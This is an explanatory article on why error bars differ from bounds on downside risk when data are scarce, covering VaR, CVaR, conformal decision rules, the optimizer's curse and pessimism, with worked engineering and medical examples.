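# Bounding Downside Risk Versus Estimating Prediction Uncertainty When Machine Learning Has Little Data

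## What do a prediction, an error bar and a bound on loss each tell a decision maker?

Machine learning fits a model to examples so that it can predict cases outside them. The model returns a prediction for any input, however unfamiliar. Verbeke, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Business*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs, which will label a camel as one or the other. Two kinds of method address the resulting error. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off each prediction may be. Risk bounding computes a limit on how badly a decision based on the prediction may turn out. The two often lead to the same choice when data are plentiful, but can lead to opposite choices when data are scarce, as a small engineering case shows.

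An engineer must decide whether to approve a new composite part for use under a stress of 700 megapascals (MPa). Each test destroys a specimen, so the engineer has tested only eight. Their strengths average 1000 MPa, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of one result from the average) of 125 MPa. The average and standard deviation come from a worked example in *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*, a US military handbook on composite materials. The 700 MPa stress and the prices below are illustrative, and the arithmetic assumes that strengths follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

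### Predictions, intervals and bounds

The point prediction, a single best guess for an unknown quantity, is 1000 MPa. This is well above the load, but it doesn't show how much strength varies from part to part. Parts that average 1000 MPa might break below 700 MPa a quarter of the time or not at all.

An error bar shows the spread around the point prediction, here 1000 ± 125 MPa. From this, the engineer knows that 700 MPa lies 2.4 standard deviations below the average, but not how often a part is that weak. A two-sided interval adds a probability. Based on eight tests, the range that should contain the next part's strength 90% of the time is 749 to 1251 MPa. Half of the permitted 10% error is used on parts stronger than 1251 MPa, which do no harm.

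A one-sided bound puts the whole allowance where the harm is. It is a number that the quantity of interest falls on the wrong side of with at most a stated probability. For the next part, the 90% lower bound is 812 MPa. (The lower end of the two-sided 90% interval, 749 MPa, doubles as a one-sided 95% bound, a frequent source of confusion.)

All of these figures are above 700 MPa, but none of them includes the cost of a break. To account for that cost, the engineer needs a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the decision maker. Loss is utility with its sign reversed. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, writes utility as u(s, a), where s is the unknown state of the world, here the part's strength, and a is the action. Suppose that approving a part that holds saves 1 thousand dollars, approving a part that breaks costs 99 thousand, and reinforcing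 the part first gives exactly 0 either way. If p is the chance of a break, approval is worth 1 − 100p thousand dollars on average, so it is better than reinforcing only when p is below 1%.

Take the eight tests at face value and p is 0.82%. Approval is worth +0.18, and the part goes into service.

### Scatter and ignorance

That calculation treats the average and spread of eight specimens as those of every part the factory will ever make. The problem involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which more data does not remove. Parts from one production line vary no matter how many are tested. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relationship, in this case the true average and spread, and more data can reduce it.

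The standard correction replaces the normal curve with Student's t distribution, a bell curve whose tails are fatter when there are fewer tests. This raises the calculated chance that the next part breaks below 700 MPa from 0.82% to 2.9%. Approval is now worth −1.9, so the engineer should reinforce the part. The decision changes only because the calculation now accounts for how few tests there were. Simeone makes the general point that acting as though fitted parameters were true ignores this uncertainty.

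The handbook sets design values in two steps that follow the same division. The first step takes a low percentile of the strength distribution, to account for the scatter that would remain no matter how many specimens were tested. The second replaces that percentile with a deliberate underestimate, to account for having tested only n specimens. If the engineer knew the whole distribution, the strength that 90% of parts exceed would be 1000 − 1.282 × 125 = 840 MPa. With eight tests, the multiplier rises to 2.583 and the figure drops to 677 MPa.

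| Strengths in MPa | From eight tests | With unlimited tests, same average and spread |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 1000 | 1000 |
| Usual error bar for the next part | ± 133 | ± 125 |
| Two-sided 90% interval for the next part | 749 to 1251 | 794 to 1206 |
| One-sided 90% bound for the next part | 812 | 840 |
| Strength that 90% of parts exceed, with 95% confidence | 677 | 840 |
| Strength that 99% of parts exceed, with 95% confidence | 456 | 709 |
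| Chance that the next part breaks below 700 | 2.9% | 0.8% |

The error bar is nearly the same in both columns. The bottom rows differ much more, because a small error in the estimated spread has a larger effect further into the tail. An engineer who looked only at the error bar would wrongly conclude that eight tests were nearly as good as a million.

The share of the margin that comes from lack of data shrinks as the number of tests grows. With eight tests, the 323 MPa between the average and the 677 MPa bound is split almost evenly between scatter and lack of data. Lack of data accounts for 62% of the margin with five tests and 16% with a hundred. These figures are for a problem with two unknown numbers. A learned model usually has far more to estimate, so it should need more examples before lack of data stops being the larger share. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) names insufficient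 data, including data on rare events, as the main source of uncertainty in AI.

The line between the two sorts of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest, because what counts as irreducible noise depends on the chosen model (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). If the engineer also measured the fibre content of each part, some of the scatter might be predictable.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce, because some ignorance disappears only when the data come from a different source. In the handbook's example, material varies from batch to batch, so testing more specimens from one batch improves the estimate of that batch's strength only. By the handbook's formula, if results within a batch have a correlation of one half, eight specimens from a single batch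 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, whereas the table above assumed eight independent specimens.

### Two meanings of "90%"

A statement such as "90% safe" can mean that this part has a 90% chance of holding, given everything known about it, or that the number came from a procedure that is right in 90% of its uses. People often confuse the two meanings, and the difference matters most when data are scarce.

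The probability attached to the 812 MPa bound describes the procedure used to compute it. If many engineers each broke eight specimens, computed a bound this way and then tested a ninth part, about nine in ten of the ninth parts would exceed their bounds. For this engineer's eight results, the true chance could be different. Suppose the specimens happened to give slightly favorable results, and the line really averages 920 MPa with a standard deviation of 160 MPa. Then only 75% of parts would exceed 812 MPa, and the engineer could not tell this from the eight results.

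A classifier's probabilities also describe groups of cases. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks for disease in retinal scans. The model is calibrated if, among the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease, 80% do show disease. By Simeone's argument, a model that gave every patient the overall disease rate would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for deciding whom to treat. Simeone therefore distinguishes a guarantee that holds for each observation from a weaker one that holds on average over observations. Conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction set by ranking a model's errors on held-out cases, provides the weaker guarantee.

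Engineering rules often need both meanings at once. In US airworthiness law, *Material strength properties and material design values* (eCFR, 1964) requires a design strength with "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" for a part whose failure would destroy a component's structural integrity, and 90 percent with the same confidence for redundant structure. The first percentage is a share of parts. The second is the method's long-run success rate, meaning that over many repeated samples, 95% of the calculated values would lie below the true percentile. The engineer's part fails both tests, with design strengths of 456 and 677 MPa respectively against a load of 700 MPa. It would pass both if unlimited tests showed the same average and spread.

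Codes can differ on which meaning they adopt, which can make their results look contradictory. The draft European structural code, *prEN 1990 Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020), sets its characteristic strength at the level that only 5% of parts should fall below. For eight tests with unknown spread, its multiplier is 2.00, which gives 750 MPa. The European figure for the weakest 5% is therefore higher than the American figure for the weakest 10%. The European multipliers match the formula for a bound on one further part, whereas the American ones give 95% confidence about the whole population. The European code then divides the strength by a further safety factor. If earlier production has already established the spread, the multiplier falls to 1.74 and the strength rises to 783 MPa, so prior knowledge can partly replace extra tests. With one test or very few, according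 to the draft, "no classical statistical interpretation is possible" and the engineer must rely on prior information.

A bound computed from little data also varies widely from sample to sample. In another example from the handbook, five specimens give a bound of 195 thousand pounds per square inch, and the next five from the same material could plausibly give anything from 180 to 220 thousand. The bound's 95% confidence level means only that it errs on the safe side most of the time.

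### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The engineer's real concern is downside risk, the chance and size of outcomes worse than they can accept. Two measures of it recur throughout the field, and both apply to the utility u of a fixed action. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the largest utility that is reached or exceeded with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR(α) = the largest v such that Pr(u ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α

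Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst α share of cases. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write it as the average of VaR over all the levels below α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀ᵅ VaR(β) dβ

Higher is better for both. Finance usually defines them on losses instead, so a high VaR is bad. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that replacing the variable with its negative converts one convention into the other.

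With α at 5% and a 2.9% chance of a break, approval has a VaR of +1, because it brings +1 with probability 97.1%, which is more than 95%. Reinforcing has a VaR of 0, so an engineer who maximised VaR would approve the part. CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of cases. For approval, breaks at −99 make up 2.9 percentage points of that 5% and parts that hold at +1 make up the other 2.1, so the CVaR is −57. An engineer who maximised CVaR would reinforce.

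VaR limits how often things go badly, as Simeone notes, but doesn't measure how badly. If the loss from a break were a hundred times larger, the VaR of approval would still be +1. With the original loss and a stricter level of 1%, it would drop to −99, because the chance of a break is above 1%. CVaR depends on both the chance and the size of the loss, so it suits questions of severity, but it is harder to estimate from data. The worst 5% of eight tests is less than half of one test, so the −57 comes almost entirely from the assumed bell curve.

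### Which data are scarce

Data are scarce for a decision when the uncertainty from having too few examples could change the choice, as it did for the engineer. No particular number of examples defines scarcity. It occurs with rare diseases, which have few patients; with tests that destroy an expensive item; and with new systems that have no operating history. These shortages differ, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

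A model trained on too few examples learns the relationship between inputs and outcomes poorly. Verbeke and colleagues cite a review that identified 2,212 studies on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. The reviewers urged developers, among other things, to report intervals because the training sets were often so small. Data can also be scarce for one group. Medical research has enrolled men far more often than women, so a model may have ample data overall but little on female patients.

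A model can have plenty of training examples and still lack calibration cases, the labelled cases kept out of training and used only to set the width of a bound. The number of calibration cases limits the confidence a bound can have. The engineer could use the weakest of the eight specimens as the bound without assuming a bell curve, but the confidence that 90% of parts are stronger would be only 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The handbook's table for this method starts at 29 specimens for a bound that 90% of parts exceed and 299 for one that 99% exceed. In a similar case in the National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012), the most extreme of 15 results bounds 95% of the population with 54% confidence, and 90% confidence requires 45 results.

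Even a large dataset can contain few failures. A driving system may log enormous distances with hardly any crashes, but a bound on harm has to describe those crashes. After a Tesla hit a truck in 2016, the company referred to "extremely rare circumstances", which Verbeke and colleagues interpret as a case of high epistemic uncertainty. The engineer has the same problem with only eight tests. If the true rate of breaks below 700 MPa were 0.8%, eight tests would show none 94% of the time. If the rate were 2.9%, which would reverse the decision, they would still show none 79% of the time.

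## Why can two options with the same prediction and error bar differ in risk?

The engineer's payoffs were lopsided, with a small gain from nearly every part and a large loss from a few. A mean and an error bar hide this even when nobody has to estimate anything. Suppose the exact probabilities of two options are known:

- Option A yields 11 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1.
- Option B yields 9 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1.

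A model that gave a prediction and a standard deviation for each option would report 10 ± 3 for both. A's mean is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9, so its standard deviation is 3. Subtracting A's outcomes from 20 gives B's, so B has the same mean and standard deviation. Squaring removes the sign, so an outcome 9 below the mean widens the error bar as much as an outcome 9 above it.

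| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 |
| VaR at 5% | 1 | 9 |
| VaR at 10% | 11 | 9 |
| CVaR at 5% | 1 | 9 |
| CVaR at 10% | 1 | 9 |
| CVaR at 20% | 6 | 9 |

At the 5% level, A's VaR is 1, because A reaches 11 only 90% of the time and the level requires 95%. B's VaR is 9, the least B ever yields. At the 10% level, 90% is enough, so A's VaR rises to 11 and an agent who maximises VaR switches from B to A. A's bad outcome has not changed, but it now falls within the worst 10% of cases, which VaR leaves out. CVaR averages over those cases, so it is still 1 for A and 9 for B. B's CVaR is higher at every level below 50%.

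A's VaR at exactly 10% also depends on how VaR is defined. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) define it as the lowest value z such that the chance of getting z or less is at least α. By this definition, A's VaR is 1 at 10% and 11 at levels slightly above 10%.

### What VaR leaves out

VaR at 5% is the least a portfolio can lose in the worst 5% of cases, though traders often describe it as the most. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point this out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, where they compare two portfolios worth 1,000 euros. In the worst 5% of cases, one always loses exactly 100 euros, while the other can lose any amount from 100 euros up. Both have a VaR of 100 euros. By this measure, a firm that insures others against an event with a probability below 5% appears to carry no risk, because it collects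 its premiums and pays nothing in more than 95% of cases.

VaR can also penalise diversification. Acerbi and colleagues take two bonds, each worth 98.9, that pay back 100 unless the issuer defaults. Each has a 3% chance of paying only 70 and a 2% chance of paying only 90, and the two issuers never default together. Each bond alone has a VaR of 8.9, so two of the same bond have a VaR of 17.8, but one of each has a VaR of 27.8. An investor who minimised VaR would therefore put everything into one bond. CVaR, also called expected shortfall, gives the opposite ranking, at 41.8 for two of the same bond and 27.8 for one of each.

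*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) described VaR as the most popular downside risk measure in finance. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for bank regulation, later replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its market risk rules to capture losses in the tail.

A sudden switch like the one between A and B also occurs in engineering. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, simulated a base station that aims a radio beam at a phone. The station's estimate of the phone's direction is off by 3 degrees to one side or the other, and α is 30%. The VaR and CVaR rules both point the beam near the middle while the more likely side has a probability between 50% and 70%. At 70%, the VaR rule swings the beam fully to the more likely side, and the phone gets a poor signal in the other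 30% of cases. The CVaR rule moves it gradually.

They then simulated a beam in the streets of Munich and required the average loss over the worst 20% of cases to stay below 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The VaR method missed this target in 53.4% of 500 trials, and the CVaR method missed it in none. The comparison favours the CVaR method because the VaR method was not designed to meet a CVaR target. Both methods had 12,000 calibration cases, so the experiment does not show how well either works with little data.

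*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) showed that definitions of CVaR that agree for continuous distributions can disagree when individual outcomes have positive probability. For A at the 20% level, the average of all outcomes at or below VaR is 10, and the average of those strictly below it is 1. The correct figure is 6, because the worst 20% of cases are half 1s and half 11s. The definition used here, the average of VaR over all levels up to 20%, gives 6.

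### When an error bar is enough

A and B differ because their outcomes are lopsided in opposite directions. If a distribution is symmetric and its shape is known, its mean and standard deviation determine everything else. For example, two options that are both normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 each have a VaR at 5% of 10 − 1.645 × 3 = 5.07 and a CVaR of 10 − 2.063 × 3 = 3.81. Acerbi and colleagues note that under normal distributions every such measure of risk is proportional to the standard deviation, so VaR has no special merit there. An engineer who knows that strengths are normally distributed, and knows their mean and standard deviation, can calculate a lower bound from the prediction and its error bar.

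If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the error bar limits the risk much less. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result, shows that the chance of falling k or more standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). For a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the chance of getting 1 or less is therefore at most 10%. Option A has exactly a 10% chance, which is the worst case for that mean and error bar.

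A symmetric prediction can also lead to lopsided payoffs. The strengths of the engineer's parts were symmetric around their average, but an unusually strong part saved no more money than an average one. To work out the risk, the engineer needed the normal curve and the prices as well as the error bar on strength.

### Which summary suits which aim

A risk-neutral agent, who wants the highest average utility, needs calibrated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, a doctor can use its forecast to calculate the true average utility of each treatment among patients who receive that forecast. Choosing the treatment with the highest average is then at least as good as any other rule based on the forecast alone.

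An agent who maximises VaR can manage with less. A prediction set is a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The agent finds the worst utility of each action over the outcomes in the set, then takes the action whose worst utility is highest. This is the max-min rule. If the set is well chosen, the agent loses nothing by discarding the rest of the distribution. Simeone gives a short proof, which rests on an identity for any fixed action a:

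VaR(α) of a = the maximum, over all sets C with Pr(s in C) ≥ 1 − α, of the minimum of u(s, a) over the states s in C

Suppose a set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and let m be the worst utility of action a within that set. The agent then gets at least m with probability at least 1 − α. VaR is the largest utility the agent can be sure of with that probability, so m cannot exceed it. The set of all states in which a yields at least its VaR reaches this limit, because it has probability at least 1 − α by the definition of VaR and its worst utility is at least VaR. The best set, meaning the one with the highest worst-case utility, therefore gives exactly VaR. Since this holds for every action, the max-min rule applied to the best set picks the action with the highest VaR.

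For option A, a 95% prediction set must contain both outcomes, so its worst case is 1. A 90% set can leave out the 1, so its worst case is 11. Like VaR, a prediction set can therefore miss a bad outcome that is rare enough to fall outside its coverage level.

Kiyani and colleagues proved the result for a stream of cases, such as patients with different symptoms. The agent sets a utility floor for each decision and aims for the highest average floor, while letting the actual utility fall below its floor in at most a share α of cases. For any such policy, the outcomes that meet the floor form a prediction set with the required coverage, and applying the max-min rule to that set gives an average floor at least as high. The best set depends on the utility function, so a prediction set built to be as small as possible still gives a valid floor, but often a lower one than necessary.

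When *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) appeared, choosing an action as if a confidence set contained every possibility was still a topic for future research. Andrews and Chen have since proved a similar result in *Certified Decisions* (2025) for unknown parameters, such as a policy's average effect. For any recommended action with a bound on its loss, some confidence set yields an action with a bound at least as tight.

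An agent who maximises CVaR needs both the set and the probabilities of the rare outcomes it leaves out. Farzaneh and Simeone show that the best action for this agent has the smallest average excess loss outside the set. Those probabilities are the hardest to estimate from few cases.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues turned their result into an algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), that works with any model that outputs probabilities. For a medical diagnosis, it works as follows.

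1. For each patient x and each probability t, compute θ(x, t), the highest utility that some single action reaches with probability at least t according to the model.
2. Choose the patient's t by maximising θ(x, t) + βt. The number β is the same for all patients and acts as a reward for coverage, so a higher β leads to higher coverage and lower floors.
3. Form the set of diagnoses for which the chosen action yields at least θ(x, t).
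4. Find the smallest β at which these sets contain the true diagnosis for at least 1 − α of the calibration cases. The count includes the new patient, with each possible diagnosis tried in turn.
5. Keep the diagnoses that pass this test and take the max-min action over them.

Because t varies between patients, the algorithm can accept a higher risk of error for patients whose floor would drop sharply if the set had to cover one more unlikely diagnosis. The guarantee applies to patients as a whole and requires the calibration cases and new patients to be statistically alike. It doesn't require accurate probabilities, so a poor model makes the floors low but still valid.

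The main experiment used the COVID-19 Radiography Database, a collection of chest X-rays with four diagnoses. Kiyani and colleagues fine-tuned a standard image classifier, Inception-v3, on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They used the following utilities:

| Action, by true condition | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
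| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Further testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a 90% chance of normal lungs, 6% of COVID-19, 3% of pneumonia and 1% of lung opacity. Doing nothing has an average utility of 9.0 and testing has 4.4, so a risk-neutral doctor sends the patient home. Any set with 95% coverage has to include both normal lungs and COVID-19. The worst-case utility is then 0 for doing nothing and 4 for testing, so a doctor following the max-min rule orders a test. With 90% coverage, the set can contain normal lungs alone, and a doctor following the same rule sends the patient home.

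Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with "best response", which calibrates the model's probabilities and then maximises expected utility, and with the max-min rule applied to prediction sets from three existing conformal methods. RAC gave the highest average floor at every α. Best response had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. At α = 2%, RAC cut that share to below 10% and lost less than 5% of average utility.

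The second experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. Recommending a film that the user rates y out of 5 has utility y − 3, and not recommending it has utility 0. At α = 5%, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2 than best response did, but its average utility was 15% lower. Both datasets are large, so these experiments test the decision rule but not how it behaves when data are scarce.

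Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, reran both experiments with 40 random seeds and found a weakness. RAC's guarantee is an average over all decisions, so frequent safe decisions can make up for a rare dangerous one, such as surgery, that fails too often. In the X-ray task, RAC never chose quarantine. With the utilities above, the max-min rule chooses quarantine only when COVID-19 is the sole diagnosis in the set, and at α = 5% RAC's sets contained 3.25 of the four diagnoses on average. The sets are large partly because RAC includes every diagnosis for which the chosen action's utility meets the floor. If the action is testing with a floor of 4, all four diagnoses belong in the set, however confident the model is. Zhu and colleagues fixed the weakness by calibrating a separate threshold for each action. This version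 chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, and its floors were slightly lower on average.

### The expected-utility objection

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a decision maker who fears bad outcomes does not need VaR or CVaR. They should give those outcomes very low utilities, keep the probabilities as they are and maximise the average utility. If the outcomes of A and B are already utilities, the two options are equally good by definition. If they are sums of money, a cautious person can convert them to utilities first. With logarithmic utility, A is worth the same as a guaranteed 8.65 and B the same as a guaranteed 9.70, so B is better.

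The X-ray results fit this objection well. For a patient who has either normal lungs or COVID-19, taking no action is the best choice on average under the table until the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43%. Leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated scores 0, only 4 points worse than testing a healthy person. Best response's mistakes therefore come at least partly from the table, which Kiyani and colleagues had ChatGPT write as a proof of concept. A doctor who finds those mistakes intolerable has reason to change the table's utilities.

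*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) made such a change by converting the utilities to losses and multiplying most of the losses from mistreating a sick patient by ten. Taking no action for a COVID-19 patient then has a loss of 100 instead of 10, and the chance of COVID-19 at which a risk-neutral doctor starts testing falls from 43% to about 6%. As α grew, best response kept actual losses low, but RAC's rose sharply because the max-min rule ignores every outcome outside the prediction set, however large the loss.

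Wang and Dobriban proposed a rule for agents who have only a prediction set but care about expected loss. It chooses the action with the lowest value of

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside, if positive)

Suppose the set contains only normal lungs and α is 10%. With the original losses, no action scores 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 and testing scores 6, so the patient goes home. With the larger losses, no action scores 10 and testing still scores 6, so the patient gets a test. Under the max-min rule, the patient goes home in both cases. In the experiment with larger losses, the new rule nearly matched best response on actual loss and almost eliminated the critical mistakes.

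The objection holds when the probabilities are reliable, but scarce data make them uncertain. Suppose the 10% chances for A and B each came from one unusual result in ten trials. At 95% confidence, the true chance of A's bad outcome could be as high as 39%, which would lower A's average to 7.1. The true chance of B's good outcome could be as low as 0.5%, but B would still average 9.05. Two options with the same estimated utility can therefore differ in how much too high the estimate could be, and converting money to utility doesn't remove that difference.

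A defender of expected utility can reply that probabilities can also describe doubt about a probability. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is a distribution over the possible chances, updates it with the data, and averages over the updated distribution. If the prior treats all chances from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the ten trials give a 17% chance of the unusual result, so A averages 9.3 and B 10.7. A prior concentrated near 10% would leave both at about 10. With so few trials, the prior affects the choice as much as the data do. Simeone's case for the Bayesian average assumes that both the model and the prior are valid. The disagreement is therefore about whether the decision maker has a trustworthy prior.

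Andrews and Chen consider a decision maker who can follow a recommendation or take a safe default with a known loss C, where losses range from 0 to 1. The recommendation comes with an upper bound on its loss that is wrong at most a share α of the time. If the decision maker follows the recommendation only when the bound is at or below C, the expected loss is at most C + α(1 − C), and this guarantee needs no prior. For a default loss of 0.3 and α of 5%, the limit is 0.335. For someone who weighs their own beliefs against the worst case, the best rule either never follows the recommendation or lies between this cutoff rule and the expected-utility rule.

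## Why does picking the best-looking option go wrong when data are scarce?

Estimates can be unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and still mislead someone who uses them to pick the best option. Suppose ten options are all truly worth 0, and the results of trying each one vary with a standard deviation of 1. A decision maker who tries each option four times and averages the results gets averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. Some land above 0 by luck, and the highest of the ten is about 0.77 on average, so the decision maker expects about 0.77 from an option worth 0.

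### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) revised their figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. If the three are equally good, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of one estimate. The curse also affects people who usually choose correctly. If the true values lie 1 standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

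Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, measure how often this happens with out-of-sample disappointment, the probability that the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds its predicted cost. With the ten worthless options, this probability is 99.9%, because the winner disappoints unless all ten averages fall below 0, which happens once in 1,024 tries. They note that the same problem is called overfitting in machine learning and has been called "error maximization" in finance. They propose distributionally robust optimisation, which scores each decision by its worst average cost over a set of distributions close to the data.

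The 2006 paper proposed a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate toward a prior guess. If the true values of such options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then an average with a standard error of 0.5 should be halved. The adjusted estimate already accounts for chance error, so choosing the option with the highest one adds no bias, but only if the prior is right.

Another remedy is to test the winner again. Fresh observations of the chosen option weren't used to choose it, so their average is unbiased. This requires more data, and it fails when the second test relies on a model with errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give an example of this failure with unlimited data. The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.9, and then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight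 line through the origin, fitted to doses assigned at random, has a slope of 0.95 and an average squared error of only about 0.03. Based on this line, the best dose is 1, with a predicted benefit of 0.95, but the true benefit there is 0. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so splitting the data doesn't reveal the mistake.

Scarce data cause a similar bias in flexible models. Developers regularise these models, holding their estimates back to prevent overfitting, and the effect is largest where there are few examples. Bastani and colleagues simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. A standard method, which fits a model and then uses it to predict the gain, estimated improvements of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported 22% to 75%. The simulation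 does not prove that those gains were false, and one of the research teams has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model. However, Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported an improvement, and found that 53 had used the vulnerable model-based evaluation.

### Overestimates do more harm than underestimates

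Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on how much a decision maker loses by trusting estimates. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and g(x) its estimate. Let x* be the truly best option and y the one with the highest estimate. The regret, which is the value lost by choosing y instead of x*, satisfies

f(x*) − f(y) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)] } + max over x of { g(x) − f(x) }

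The first square bracket is how much worse option x is than the best one. The next is how far the estimate for x falls below its true value. Because of the minimum over x, the sum of these two terms is small as long as one good option has an estimate that isn't much too low. The final term is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if no option looks much better than it is.

The bound follows from splitting the regret into f(x*) − g(y) and g(y) − f(y). Since y has the highest estimate, f(x*) − g(y) is the minimum of f(x*) − g(x) over all x, which is the first term of the bound after f(x) cancels. The other part, g(y) − f(y), is the overestimate of one option, so it can't exceed the largest overestimate.

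The table applies the bound to three options.

| | True value | Estimates when the best option looks too bad | Estimates when the worst option looks too good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Option Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Option Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen option | | Y | Z |
| Regret | | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Underestimating X by 0.6 leads to picking Y, which is only 0.1 worse. Overestimating Z by 0.9 leads to picking Z, which is 0.8 worse than X. Underestimates would do that much harm only if they made both X and Y look worse than Z.

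The risk of picking a bad option grows with the number of options that have little data. Buckman and colleagues describe a choice among 1,000 actions that each pay either 1 or 0. The first pays 99% of the time, and the other 999 pay 1% of the time. The data contain 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. About ten of the others will pay on their only try, giving them an average of 1, compared with about 0.99 for the first action. Someone who picks the action with the highest average will therefore almost always choose one that pays 1% of the time, despite having nearly 11,000 observations.

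### Pessimism

Pessimism means choosing the option with the highest lower bound on its value, instead of the one with the highest estimated value. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the rule as choosing the action a that maximises r(a) − b(a), where r(a) is the average observed reward and b(a) is a penalty that shrinks with more observations.

Suppose option P averaged 0.6 over 4 observations and option Q averaged 0.4 over 100, with a standard deviation of 1 for single observations. The one-sided 95% lower bounds are

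- P: 0.6 − 1.645 × 1/√4 = −0.22
- Q: 0.4 − 1.645 × 1/√100 = 0.24

A decision maker who goes by the averages chooses P, and a pessimist chooses Q. If all true values were equally plausible beforehand, P would have about a 65% chance of being the better option. The pessimist still chooses Q because P could be much worse than it looks. Bayesian shrinkage can also favor Q. If the true values of such options vary around 0 with a standard deviation below about 0.69, Q has the higher adjusted estimate, and above that P does.

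Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, give a short argument for why pessimism limits regret. Let V be the true value of an option and L its lower bound. The regret is the sum of three differences:

[V(best) − L(best)] + [L(best) − L(chosen)] + [L(chosen) − V(chosen)]

The middle difference is at most zero because the pessimist chose the option with the highest L, and the last is at most zero because L is a lower bound. The regret is therefore at most V(best) − L(best), the amount by which the bound understates the best option's value. This gap is small if the best option has plenty of data, even if the other options have very little. In terms of the earlier bound, pessimism removes the overestimate term and leaves the underestimate term.

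If all options have the same number of observations and the same spread, pessimism doesn't change their ranking. With the ten worthless options, each gets a penalty of 0.82, so the same option wins. Buckman and colleagues make the general point that subtracting a constant from every estimate achieves nothing. The bound can still change the decision if an alternative has a known value. Suppose the decision maker could keep an existing product worth exactly 0.2. The winner's average of 0.77 is above 0.2, but its lower bound of −0.05 is below it, so a pessimist keeps the product.

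A correction can therefore make the forecast more accurate without improving the choice among the ten. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, shows that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants, for example, an accurate value for the winner or the lowest regret.

### Bounds must widen as the number of options grows

The argument for pessimism assumes that every lower bound holds at once. A 95% bound fails 5% of the time, so with ten independent options the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten options are equally good, that is also the chance that the chosen option's bound is too high, because the chosen option has the highest bound.

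The usual fix is to divide the allowed error rate by the number of options. With ten options and a total error rate of 5%, each bound may fail 0.5% of the time, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.576. The table shows the effect when every option's true value is 0 and each has four observations.

| Number of options | Average estimate of the winner | Chance that some 95% bound is too high | Penalty needed for 95% confidence in all bounds |
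|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 40% | 1.29 |
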